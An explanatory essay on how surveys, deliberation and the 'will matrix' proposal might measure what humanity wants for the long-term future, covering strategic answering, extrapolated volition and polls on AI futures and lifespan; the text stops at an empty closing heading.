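# Finding out what humanity wants for the long-run future: surveys, written statements and deliberation

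## A table of people and possible futures

Elections, opinion polls and market research record what people want from a candidate, a policy or a product, usually over the next few years. A smaller body of research covers what people want for the long run: how humans should live 100 or 500 years from now, which technologies they should use, and who or what should make the decisions. Pollsters, political theorists, peacebuilders and AI researchers have all worked on this, mostly separately.

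A government, an international body or an advanced AI system that set out to act on what humanity wants for the coming centuries would need evidence of what that is, and this work is meant to provide it. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that solving the alignment problem means making sure that AI reliably pursues "what we collectively really want over the long-term", which assumes that somebody can find out what we want. At present, developers mostly decide for themselves. Anthropic published a new "constitution" for its model Claude in January 2026. The political theorist Hélène Landemore points out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote it with advice from the model and a handful of outside experts, but without the millions of people who use Claude.

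Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded much research on AI safety, spoke in 2017 at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Audiences almost always asked him whose values an AI system should follow. Tallinn said that nobody has the complete list of human values, that the values keep changing, and that what people say they value differs from what they do value. He therefore called for a "global preference discovery mechanism" to collect the world's opinions about what a good future looks like. Everyone would have to be able to see how it worked, and it would have to be hard to game or corrupt. It would probably also need a rule modelled on the veil of ignorance, under which people could benefit from the mechanism only as random members of humanity, not as holders of a particular position. Tallinn hoped that the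 mechanism would eventually guide a superhuman AI, but he offered no design for it.

Later proposals are more specific about how to ask people. Confino (2024), in *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to ‘love humanity’*, reports Altman's thought experiment in which an AI talks with every person for a couple of hours about their values and must then decide what to do, given that it cannot please everyone. In August 2026, Landemore proposed a global consultation through the chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Meta, each of which reaches roughly a billion people a month.

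### The will matrix

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) gives the most explicit account of what such a consultation would produce. Its lead author works at Remesh, which makes software for consulting large groups. The paper describes a table called a will matrix, in which each row stands for one living person and each column for an item, which can be any content describing a feature of a possible future. The paper's examples include the written wish "Keep global temperature under 15°C", the answer "To never starve" to a question about what a person wants for their children, and a virtual-reality tour of a newly designed city. Each cell holds a number for how well the item fits what that person wants at the time.

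*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) traces tables of this shape to semiometry, a method that Jean-François Steiner developed in the late 1970s. Participants rated how much they liked each of 200 to 300 words on a seven-point scale, and analysts looked for the few dimensions that explained most of the variation in the ratings. One dimension ran from duty to pleasure. Online shops and film services now keep similar tables of customers and products. Konya and colleagues put features of the future in the columns instead of words or products.

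An institution has to choose between whole futures, however, and each column describes only a single feature. A second set of numbers makes the connection. Let w_ij be person i's rating of item j, and let m_jk be the degree to which a possible state of the world k realises item j. Then:

score of state k for person i = Σ_j (w_ij × m_jk)

To compute the sum, one multiplies the person's rating of each item by the degree to which the future realises that item, and adds up the results.

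This example table covers three people and three items. An entry is 1 if the person wants the item, −1 if the person does not want it and 0 if the person is indifferent. The last two rows give the values of m for two possible futures, S and T.

| | Ageing is ended | Most people live off Earth | Humans keep the final say over machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bo | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chen | 1 | −1 | (blank) |
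| Future S | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Future T | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Future S scores 1 + 0 = 1 for Amina, −1 + 1 = 0 for Bo and 1 − 1 = 0 for Chen, a total of 1. Future T scores 1 for Amina, 1 for Bo and whatever Chen would have put in the blank cell, so its total is 2 plus Chen's missing answer. T wins if Chen would have answered 1 or 0, and ties with S if Chen would have answered −1.

Adding up the three people's scores is only one way to combine them. Konya and colleagues take no firm position on which rule to use, and the choice matters even in a table this small. Suppose we instead rank the futures by the lowest score any person gives them. Under S, the lowest score is 0. Under T, it equals Chen's answer, which could be 1, 0 or −1. So if Chen opposes human control (−1), S beats T, whereas addition gave a tie.

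The formula also treats each item as separate from the rest. If Bo objects to ending ageing only in a world that machines run, no single rating of "ageing is ended" can express that. One could add a column for each combination of features, but three features that are either present or absent already give eight combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. Konya and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness: people want some things only as a means to others, and a plain table probably cannot represent those links. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, presents the formula as an approximation, on the grounds that nobody can rate every possible future and a limited set of objectives has to stand in for them.

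That later paper also gives the best argument for splitting the calculation in two. Suppose a member of the public, Alice, rates a chatbot's replies to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, but she has no medical training and may favour a harmful reply. Her rating mixes what she wants with her guess about what will work. If she rates only the goal, people with better knowledge can estimate which replies serve it. An action's score is then the sum, over all the goals, of the group's rating of each goal multiplied by how much the action changes the probability of reaching it.

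In the example above, the group's totals for the three items are 1, 0, and 2 plus Chen's missing answer. Suppose a research programme would raise the chance of ending ageing by 30 percentage points and lower the chance that humans keep the final say by 20 points. Its score is 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 × (2 + Chen's answer), which is −0.3, −0.1 or +0.1 if Chen's answer is 1, 0 or −1. The score depends just as much on the estimates of 30 and 20 points. Mental health professionals supplied the corresponding estimates in the 2024 experiments, which concerned chatbot replies, but no profession has comparable experience with events centuries away.

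### How long it would take to ask everyone

Most cells in a real table would be blank. Each item pairs a possible feature of the future with a date, and there is no clear limit to the number of either. "Most people live off Earth" is one item for 2100 and another for 2200. Births and deaths keep changing the rows, and people change their minds.

To show how little of the table could be filled by asking people, Konya and colleagues consider a version that is far too small, in which each living person contributes exactly one item. With about 8 billion people, this table has 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns. Everyone has a connected device and can rate an item in ten seconds. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a person who did nothing else, not even sleep, would rate about 3.16 million items in a year. That is 0.04% of the person's row and, since everyone works at the same speed,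 0.04% of the whole table. Finishing would take about 2,500 years, which Konya and colleagues describe as "over 30 lifetimes".

A larger population would not help, because each additional person adds another item for everyone to rate. At the same pace, Altman's couple of hours per person would allow 720 ratings, or about one cell in every 11 million.

These figures assume that everyone rates everyone else's item, and smaller versions of the table are quite feasible. At ten seconds per item, each person can rate 200 fixed items in about 33 minutes. If a thousand people each contribute one item, they can fill all million cells in under three hours each. Ten seconds is optimistic for a question like the end of ageing, which many people have never considered, but the shorter list would be feasible even at a minute per item. Researchers who limit the people and items have to treat a small part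 of the table as a guide to the rest, even where statistical methods can predict some of the blanks.

### What a sample has to represent

"Representative" has more than one meaning in this field. Revel and Pénigaud note that opinion polls assume a small random sample resembles the whole population. Designers of discussion software often call a statement representative if people who otherwise have little in common endorse it. For the will matrix, it helps to ask separately whether the people, the items and the ratings are representative, since a study can do well on one and badly on another.

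The people in a study may differ from those they represent. In the example, replacing Bo with a second person who answers exactly as Amina does raises the total for S from 1 to 2, and S then wins if Chen opposes human control. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, said the institute had asked "humanity" in its poll on superintelligence, which is accurate only if the respondents represent people in every country. Konya and colleagues suggest that small local teams recruit participants in each country and territory, and that the project publish participants' blurred locations so that outsiders can compare them with the distribution of the world's population. This comparison would reveal a missing region, but not that a sample with the right number of Nigerians included only students in Lagos.

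Landemore concedes that a consultation of chatbot users would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men and later generations corrected the exclusion. The comparison holds only as long as the first version stays open to change, so her plan includes slower rounds of online deliberation and citizens' assemblies that could amend or replace it. The will matrix still has rows only for people now alive, so the people who would live in the 2200s have no say in it.

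The choice of items can also change the totals. Suppose the example had a fourth column, "nobody dies of old age", and everyone rated it as they rated "ageing is ended". Future S realises this item too, so its total would rise from 1 to 2. Another paraphrase would raise it to 3, which T can at best equal, even though the sample is the same three people and nobody has changed their mind. Pollsters can compare their respondents with a census, but there is no complete list of possible futures from which to draw items at random. Konya and colleagues would have a language model generate a very large number of questions, predict the answers to each, and keep the questions whose answers overlap least. This would reduce duplication, but the range of items would then depend on what the model can anticipate.

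The best items to include also depend on who will use the table. A legislature passes a few lasting laws at a time, so Konya and colleagues would give it items that concern many people, attract agreement and change slowly. An AI agent takes millions of varied actions, so it needs the widest possible range of items. These should include items that divide people, because items that everyone supports do not show the limits of acceptable action.

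Finally, the ratings can mislead even when the table has the right people and items. Konya and colleagues give the example of a person who opposes a tax law because they think it will raise their taxes, when it would lower them. The recorded −1 is a poor guide to how that person would rate the law if they knew the facts. Other ratings may be hasty or out of date. If people rate only the items they feel strongly about, the recorded ratings will also be more extreme than the missing ones. For these reasons, Konya and colleagues want participants to take part voluntarily, have enough time to think, and know that their votes will influence what happens.

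Aviv Ovadya, one of the paper's co-authors, attached a statement of misgivings to it. Ovadya warned that talk of a "will of humanity signal" might suggest that such a signal is sufficient even when it comes mainly from a poll, without the context that a deliberative and democratic process provides. Revel and Pénigaud go further and doubt that a collective will exists apart from the procedures used to represent it.

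### Ways of filling the table

In a questionnaire, researchers write the items and a sample of people rates them. For example, *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success, and found that 68% want humans to make all major decisions. In a collective response system such as Polis or Remesh, participants write short statements and rate some of the statements written by others. Interviews let people answer at length and in their own words, but someone must still turn their answers into ratings. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewed Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. In deliberation, a sample of people learns about a question and discusses it with others before giving a rating. Statistical models predict a person's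 missing ratings from the ratings that the person and others have already given. Language models can make similar predictions from an interview, an essay or a few demographic facts, even for items that nobody has rated yet.

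## When an answer counts as evidence of what a person wants

The answers these methods produce may not reveal what people want. Someone who clicks "agree" may be expressing a firm wish, guessing, being polite to an interviewer or trying to influence the result. Konya and colleagues propose that an answer shows what a person wants only if giving it changes the future in a way the person understands, a strict test that an ordinary opinion poll would fail.

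### The argument from Hobbes

The argument for this test has four steps:

1. A person's will is the judgement that the person reaches at the end of deliberation and then acts on.
2. Other people can therefore observe it only in deliberate, voluntary acts.
3. Answering a question about the future is an act of this kind only if the answer affects the future, and if the people giving and collecting the answer both understand how.
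4. A poll that changes nothing therefore does not measure will.

Step 1 comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who defined will as "the last appetite, or aversion, immediately adhering to the action". His definition concerns one act at one moment. When a person wavers over whether to leave the house, the inclination they finally act on is their will. Konya and colleagues extend the definition to everything a person would finally judge, across all possible futures. They reason that technology has widened the reach of our acts, since pressing a button can launch a rocket. This is a large extension, because most people have never deliberated about life in the year 2300 and have no act before them that would affect it, so by Hobbes's definition they don't yet have a will on the matter.

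To see what step 3 requires, imagine a screen that shows the item "Most people live off Earth" above three buttons. Button A makes that future more likely, button B makes it less likely and button C has no effect. If the participant knows this and chooses freely after some thought, the click translates directly into a number in the will matrix. Democratic elections work this way, because a constitution sets out what the votes do. Konya and colleagues also cite a Polis consultation on ride-sharing rules in Taiwan and a Remesh consultation that supported UN peacemaking in Libya. Purchases qualify only in part, because many are not deliberate and the deliberate ones show only that a person wants to own a thing or use a service.

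Step 3 is also the weakest step. A person who answers a pollster acts voluntarily too, and may have thought hard. But a careless answer, such as a hasty "no" to ending ageing, has no consequences for the respondent. That makes poll answers weaker evidence, though they can still be true. The economists Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, report that polls taken shortly before referendums and two-candidate elections are on average excellent predictors of the vote, even though poll answers don't decide the outcome. Answers to questions about 2300, however, can't be checked against a later vote.

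Konya and colleagues treat the boundary between preference and will as movable. They exclude preferences that show only in mindless behaviour, such as swiping through a social media feed, and preferences too weak to prompt any act. But they write that every considered preference about the future might count as will if acting took no effort. They keep the narrower word partly because they find "the will of humanity" more inspiring.

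### A proof with two actions and two items

An appendix to the paper sets out to prove that clicks can have the effect that participants expect, as long as at least one institution or AI system acts on the results. Suppose an AI agent can take only two actions. Action 1 brings about item 1 but not item 2, and action 2 does the reverse. The agent adds up everyone's ratings of the item that each action would bring about, and takes the action with the higher total. Let w₁ and w₂ be one voter's ratings of the two items, and let R₁ and R₂ be the totals from everyone else. The values of the two actions are:

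V₁ = w₁ + R₁  and  V₂ = w₂ + R₂

Before the voter votes, w₁ and w₂ are both 0, and item 1 leads item 2 by R₁ − R₂ (a negative number if it is behind). Clicking button A for item 1 sets w₁ to c. If everyone else's votes stay the same, the lead becomes c + R₁ − R₂, which is an increase of c if c is positive. Clicking button B instead sets w₁ to −c and reduces the lead by c. If the voter chooses between the two items, and the software adds b to the chosen one and subtracts b from the other, the lead changes by 2b.

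A bigger lead does not always change the decision. If action 1 is a thousand points behind and c is 1, the agent still takes action 2. Konya and colleagues therefore treat the other people's totals as uncertain, so that a click raises the probability of action 1. With billions of voters, the rise would be tiny, as it is in a national election. The agent must also be right about the effects of its actions.

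The paper notes in a footnote that the proof can fail if a statistical model fills in the missing ratings, because one person's vote then also changes the predictions for other people, and R₁ and R₂ no longer stay fixed. It suggests that these effects are probably small compared with the change in the voter's own cell, but they can add up. Suppose c is 1, and a click in favour of item 1 leads the model to raise the predicted rating of item 2 by 0.00001 for each of a million other people. The total for item 2 rises by 10, so the click has helped action 2. This matters because the paper proposes to predict nearly the whole table from a fixed number of votes per person.

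### What economists require of a survey

Economists reached a similar condition through contingent valuation, which uses surveys to ask people whether they would pay a stated amount for something no shop sells, such as cleaner air in their city. Carson and Groves call a question consequential if respondents believe their answers might influence a decision they care about. If their answers have no chance of influencing the decision, or they don't care about the outcome, every answer leaves them equally well off, and economic theory cannot predict which one they will give.

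This condition is easier to meet, because any chance of influence is enough. Suppose a survey has a 1% chance of deciding some matter, and that if it does, a person's honest answer would bring them a benefit worth 10 and a false answer a benefit worth 4. The honest answer is then worth 0.1 and the false one 0.04. The honest answer is better at any probability above zero, but at zero both are worth nothing.

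Carson and colleagues tested this in 2004 by varying the probability that a vote on a public good would be binding. The share of people voting yes was the same at every probability above zero, but when the vote could not bind at all, the results were overestimates.

By this standard, a poll on the long-run future could be consequential if respondents think a government or an AI company may act on it. Carson and Groves consider it implausible that anyone would pay for a survey while clearly intending to ignore it. Respondents must also care about the outcome, though, and they may not if the survey is about 2200, since they will not live to see it.

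### Reasons to answer falsely

Once answers have consequences, people may do better by misreporting what they want. Carson and Groves find that answering truthfully is a person's best choice, whatever other people do, only under narrow conditions. People must face a single question with two options, such as keeping the present air quality or paying for a better one. Everyone must be required to pay if the improvement goes ahead, the offer must be final, and the answer must not affect any other decision. Carson and Groves say these conditions are often hard and sometimes impossible to meet.

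With a third option, honest answering is generally no longer guaranteed to be the best policy. Suppose someone likes option C best, the status quo A second and option B least. If they believe that C has little support and that B might win, they do better to answer A. Honesty becomes the best policy again if the respondent has no idea how others will answer. Collins and Vossler tested that case in a 2009 laboratory experiment, in which they assigned the subjects' preferences and made each of the three options equally likely to attract the other votes. Apart from some mistakes, the subjects' choices were consistent with honest answering.

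A will matrix asks for hundreds of ratings that feed into the same decisions, unlike a single question with two options. Even in the two-action example, a voter can gain by answering falsely. Suppose a voter wants both items, but wants item 1 more. If the voter honestly clicks button A for both, each action gains c and the lead of action 1 does not change. If the voter clicks A for item 1 and B for item 2, that lead grows by 2c. The false click helps the voter because every click does what the voter was told it would do, but the table now records that this person opposes something they want.

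Some survey results fit this kind of behaviour. People who say in surveys that they would donate to a project give much less when the time comes, as one would expect if they say yes to get the project started and then let others pay. Respondents also show more interest in new products than buyers later do, which may help bring those products to market, and object more to the prices of existing products than shoppers do, which may help bring those prices down. In a 2003 experiment, Palomé assigned each subject a value for a good and found that about half the subjects reported it truthfully, 41% understated it and 12% overstated it. Some of the misreports may be errors, which are common in such experiments.

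Carson and Groves argue that distorted answers still contain useful information if the analyst works out which way incentives bias them. To do this, the analyst has to know which decision the respondents had in mind. Konya and colleagues want many governments, companies and AI systems to use their table, and accept that nobody can list these users in advance, so an analyst could hardly correct for strategic answers. Participants also could not understand what their votes will do, though Konya and colleagues' own test requires them to.

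### Safeguards

Konya and colleagues propose several protections. The project would publish the raw votes and the code of the model that predicts the missing ones, so that outsiders could check both. An international organisation without close legal ties to any one country would run it. An endowment would pay for it indefinitely, so that no funder could threaten to withdraw. The project's rules would prevent any single employee from steering the results.

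These measures guard against dishonest organisers, because anyone who suspected the organisation of altering the totals could download the votes and recalculate them. They do much less to prevent strategic voting, because a strategic vote looks exactly like a sincere one. Openness may even encourage it. With three options, honesty is the best policy when voters don't know how others have answered, but the proposed service would let anyone look up the current state of the table. With the model's code, an organised group could also calculate which votes would shift the most predictions.

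Publishing individual votes is also risky because a long row of ratings might identify a person, even with blurred locations. Revel and Pénigaud point out that secret ballots protect voters from coercion, that public ones make them answerable to others, and that the two can produce different results.

Changing what people want may also be easier than falsifying their votes. The more power the table has, the more a government or company gains by persuading people before they answer. Konya and colleagues list this as an open problem. Tallinn's rule that people may benefit only as random members of humanity would remove much of the motive, but nobody has explained how to enforce it.

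### Whether there is a will to find

So far the argument has assumed that people have something definite to reveal or conceal. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues question this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). In economics, a preference is just an ordering of two options. They argue that people construct such orderings from their reasons and values, and cite work by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. Revel and Pénigaud cite the same work for the claim that people often have no informed opinion ready when asked.

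Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person judges the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against one another where possible, and then decides. A rating records only the decision. Two people may both rate "ageing is ended" −1, one because only the rich would get the treatment and the other because a human life ought to have an end. Free treatment for everyone would satisfy the first person but not the second. Their ratings don't show this difference, so without the reasons it is hard to predict how either would rate a new item.

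Sometimes the weighing fails. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option and yet not find them equally good. If they were, a slightly higher salary in one country would settle the choice, but it may well not. The example table has no entry for this state, which is neither indifference nor a missing answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 in which people had such gaps in their preferences.

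Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also separate what people want for themselves from what they judge best overall. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted short stories, but still think it shouldn't do so once they consider the law and the writers. Anyone asking about life in 2200 has to make clear which kind of judgement they want, especially since no respondent will be alive to benefit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards that suit each system's role and that the people affected have agreed on, rather than the summed preferences of humanity. People's answers would still be needed as evidence of what those standards should be.

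Defenders of the will matrix can reply that will, in Hobbes's sense, is a product of deliberation. A judgement that someone forms while answering is still their own, and Konya and colleagues date every cell because they expect its value to change. This is a good reply as long as different fair ways of asking lead a person to the same judgement. If one wording leads to yes and an equally fair one leads to no, the cell has no single correct value.

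Revel and Pénigaud make a related argument about groups, giving several reasons for calling the collective will indeterminate. One is that reasonable voting rules can produce different winners from the same rankings. Suppose four voters rank three candidates in the order a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. If everyone votes for their favourite, a wins with four of the seven votes. If each first place earns two points and each second place one, b wins by 9 points to 8. They add that preferences depend on the available options, the media and the method of voting, and that political theorists do not agree on what a general will would be.

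In Revel and Pénigaud's view, a group can have "reasonable representations" of its will. These respond to real changes in what people want and interpret those wants so that citizens can reflect on them, but they may be wrong. Revel and Pénigaud compare them to a compass, which helps people find their way but does not fix the route.

Konya and colleagues define the will of humanity as the set of all individual wills, including those that conflict, so two voting rules can give different results from the same will matrix without any cell being wrong. The difference matters when an institution has to act, because it must then choose a rule. In a statement in the 2023 paper, Ovadya raises the concern that the phrase "aligning the future with the will of humanity" could suggest that humanity is a monolith with coherent goals. Ovadya still signed the paper and supports a public record of what people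 deeply want as one input to collective decisions.

Revel and Pénigaud likewise oppose letting such a record decide anything by itself. Citizens can see how officials count ballots, but they cannot verify that a language model gave every contribution equal attention, and they cannot hold it responsible for the result. This objection seems to conflict with the demand that answers have consequences. Both can be satisfied if answers influence decisions without settling them, as in a consultation that a government must consider but may reject. The 2004 experiment gives this compromise some support, since votes with a low chance of being binding drew as many yes answers as those with a high chance. However, it did not test advisory consultations, where people have a much vaguer idea of how their answers will affect the decision than they do when they know the probability that a vote will bind.

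### What people would want if they knew more

A sincere answer with real consequences can still rest on a mistake. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's request is deliberate and voluntary, and he knows that it will get him box A, so it passes the test that Konya and colleagues set. But Yudkowsky holds that in an important sense Fred wants box B, and he calls this Fred's volition.

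Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, this is what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we want to be and had grown up further together. The AI would work this out from detailed models of people's minds, perhaps complete readouts of their brains, and would act only where the extrapolated wishes agree.

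A decision based on a motive the person rejects is harder to interpret than one based on a factual error. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and gives as his reason that Steve hurts people. The AI finds that Fred's real motive is hatred, that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided on it.

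Three rough measures indicate how far to trust an extrapolation:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the correction about the boxes at once.
- Spread is how unpredictable the result is, as when there is a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would refuse the banana if offered it and complain if not.

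Agreement between people depends on how strong and clear their preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant descendants would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp, Yudkowsky sees no case for filling our lives with it now, but a good case for not letting anyone destroy the cheesecake we have.

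Konya and colleagues describe this kind of extrapolation as correcting the will matrix by replacing ratings based on false beliefs with the ratings people would give if they understood reality perfectly. That works for Fred's boxes, but it is much less clear what to do when learning changes the person. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about a mathematical game. If enough education would turn the hunter-gatherer into the scientist, it is hard to say why the scientist's wishes should count as the hunter-gatherer's own. Yudkowsky himself raises the problem in another version of his example, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who would need years of teaching before he could say how to design an AI. Different courses of events would produce Freds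 with different designs, and the present Fred might not recognise any of them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think an AI system could in principle estimate what people would prefer with better information or more thought. But values also drift, or change when people take up a new way of life or adapt to oppressive conditions, and the later values are then no better informed than the earlier ones. The researchers find it far from clear how to put extrapolated volition into practice.

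Letting anyone overrule what people say they want is also dangerous. Yudkowsky warns that humans are poor at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering for other people's good. He would have one human extrapolate another's wishes only as far as the other person would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and no politician should claim to follow Fred's volition over his protests. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligent AI.

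Researchers can study short extrapolations by giving people the facts and time to think, then asking them again, as deliberative polls do. No living person's answer could confirm or refute a longer extrapolation, because by definition the person would not understand it. If people's wishes prove too unpredictable or contradictory to extrapolate, Yudkowsky says the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

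## Questionnaires about the far future

A questionnaire fills the will matrix one column at a time, because everyone in the sample answers the same item in the same words.

Many survey questions about the future do not belong in the table because they ask what people expect rather than what they want. Napolitan News Service's *Colonies on the Moon or Mars in 50 Years?* (2026) reports that 35% of American voters think such colonies are at least somewhat likely, but a voter who expects colonies may dislike them. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) collects experts' forecasts about computers with experiences of their own. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes a representative survey in which US adults guessed how many years away several kinds of AI were. Among people who did not answer "never", the median guess in 2023 was two years for artificial general intelligence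 and five for human-level AI, although the two terms mean nearly the same thing. Questions about what people want are at least as sensitive to wording as these questions about what they expect.

### A choice of twelve futures

In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) asked readers of his book *Life 3.0* and other visitors to the Future of Life Institute's website about the coming millennia. The page presents the first 14,866 responses. People said whether they wanted superintelligent AI, who should control it if it arrived, whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious, and whether life should spread into the cosmos. They also chose among twelve scenarios. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a line or two.

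In the "egalitarian utopia", humans, cyborgs and uploads (minds that run on computers) live together in peace because they have abolished property and everyone has a guaranteed income. In the "libertarian utopia", they also live alongside superintelligent machines, and property rights keep the peace. A "protector god" looks after human happiness but hides so well that many people doubt it exists. A "gatekeeper" AI does little except prevent anyone from building another superintelligence. Under "reversion", humanity returns to a pre-technological life like that of the Amish. In other scenarios, AI replaces us or keeps some of us like zoo animals, or we destroy ourselves before it arrives.

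The respondents chose themselves, so the large number of answers does not make them representative. Even with a perfect sample, the answers would be hard to interpret because each scenario combines several features. The two utopias differ both in how they treat property and in whether superintelligent machines live among us, so a vote for the egalitarian one could be a vote against property owners or against the machines. The will matrix requires a rating for each feature, which can't be worked out from a choice between whole scenarios. Some of the names are also loaded, such as "1984" for a surveillance state that bans certain AI research.

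People answering in 2017 were also limited to Tegmark's twelve scenarios, so anyone who thought it was too early to choose had to pick one anyway or skip the question. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a forum post, sorts more recent proposals into clusters, several of which have no counterpart among the twelve. In one, communities live by different values and everyone keeps the right to leave. In another, humanity puts off all permanent choices until it understands more about what is worth wanting. In a third, humans make a deal with their AI successors and keep a limited part of the universe. The post treats these as ingredients that one future could combine rather than as rival options.

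A longer list helps only up to a point. *60+ Possible Futures* contains five times as many scenarios, and its compiler promised to add any distinct scenario readers suggested that had at least a 0.01% chance of happening. The result still depends on what the readers of one forum can imagine. People who settle for the nearest option also give the same answers as people who found exactly what they wanted.

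### Who should decide

The institute commissioned a more conventional survey eight years later. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the answers 2,000 US adults gave between 29 September and 5 October 2025. They first read short descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI. 5% wanted companies to develop either kind as quickly as possible, and 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development.

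The headline figure for superhuman AI, 64%, combines people who think nobody should develop it until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable with people who think nobody should ever develop it. In a table of wishes about the far future, someone who wants superhuman AI once it is safe might rate "superhuman AI exists in 2200" at +1, while someone who never wants it would rate it −1. For expert-level AI, the institute does report the two answers separately: 40% would wait for proof of safety and 17% would never allow it.

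When a survey has no "not until it is safe" option, cautious people may give the same answer as outright opponents. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes a YouGov survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 63% of voters supported regulation to prevent superintelligence from ever being achieved. Only 17% chose "never" in the 2025 survey, but that survey asked about expert-level AI rather than superintelligence, which must explain part of the gap.

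When asked who should determine the path of advanced AI, respondents put international scientific organisations first and national government agencies a very close second. Around half favoured one of the two kinds of scientific organisation on the list, international or independent. The ranking might have been different if the institute had combined these into one option.

Scientists were also British adults' most common choice to decide how humanity should respond to a message from aliens. For *SETI and Democracy*, Hatfield and Trueblood (2020) commissioned the polling company Survation to question about 2,000 people in September 2019. Respondents imagined that scientists had received an unmistakable message from a distant planet, and chose how humanity should decide on a response. According to IFLScience, a science news site, 39.3% chose a team of scientists, 14.8% elected representatives,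 11% a referendum and 11% a citizens' assembly of randomly selected adults. About a quarter chose none of the four.

Few people wanted a referendum, but 69% could say how they would vote in one, with 56% for making contact and 13% against. In a 2015 YouGov poll that Hatfield and Trueblood cite for comparison, 46% of Britons favoured communicating with aliens and 33% opposed it, two and a half times the opposition in the later poll. That poll asked how people would vote in a planet-wide referendum and let them say they would not take part. This wording may not explain the whole difference, because the polls were also four years apart.

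### How long people want to live

More surveys have asked about ageing than about any other item in the example table, and their results range from strong support for endless life to almost none. In early 2025 a private individual paid an online polling company to ask a few hundred Americans whether they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth if they could change their minds at any time. Two thirds (66%) said yes, 14% said no and 20% were not sure. An earlier survey asked about 900 American adults about a pill that would let them live forever at their current age. Futurism reports that 33% said they would take it, 42% said no and 25% were unsure. The pill would keep a person of 75 at that age, which is a much worse offer than permanent youth.

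Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, tested how health affects the desire for a longer life. They asked 1,000 people under three conditions whether they wanted to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. When respondents could keep either a youthful mind or a youthful body, but not both, 65.3% chose 85. When they could keep both, 79.7% chose 120 or more, and 42% of the whole sample chose to live indefinitely. Donner and colleagues conclude that people turn down longer lives because they picture extra years of frailty.

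The same respondents answered under all three conditions, so they could see that only health changed, which probably exaggerated its effect. The difference was much smaller but still clear in a repeat with 1,500 people on another platform, where 74.4% wanted to reach 120 or more with guaranteed health and 57.4% without it.

Guaranteed health did not have the same effect in Singapore. *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications* (Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a door-to-door survey of 2,003 adults there in 2024. Even when asked to suppose that they could keep their best physical and mental health forever, about 65% wanted to live to between 60 and 90, and only about 8% wanted to live beyond 120. The researchers suggest a cultural explanation, since earlier studies found that people in East Asia want shorter lives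 than Westerners do.

The answer options differed too. The lowest option in Donner and colleagues' survey was 85 years, while the Singapore list began with "not more than 60 years" and rose in steps of 30 years to "more than 150", with no option to live indefinitely. Someone who wanted exactly 120 years would also count towards the 79.7% in the American survey but not the 8% in Singapore. This difference in counting cannot account for the gap, because even if everyone in Singapore outside the 60-to-90 group had wanted 120 years or more, the share would be only about 35%. But a list that starts lower may make an ordinary lifespan look like the normal choice, and we cannot separate that effect from culture with either survey.

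An open question avoids suggesting a set of answers. Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91* (2025) reports how 8,750 US adults responded when asked to enter the age they wanted to live to. The question did not mention health. 29% wanted to reach 100 or more, 16% gave an age below 80 and 8% did not answer. However, the questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2025) shows that the box accepted nothing above 200, so people who wanted to live longer, or forever, had to enter 200. If 1% of those who answered had wanted to live to 1,000 but entered 200, the average would have been 8 years too low.

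### For oneself or for everyone

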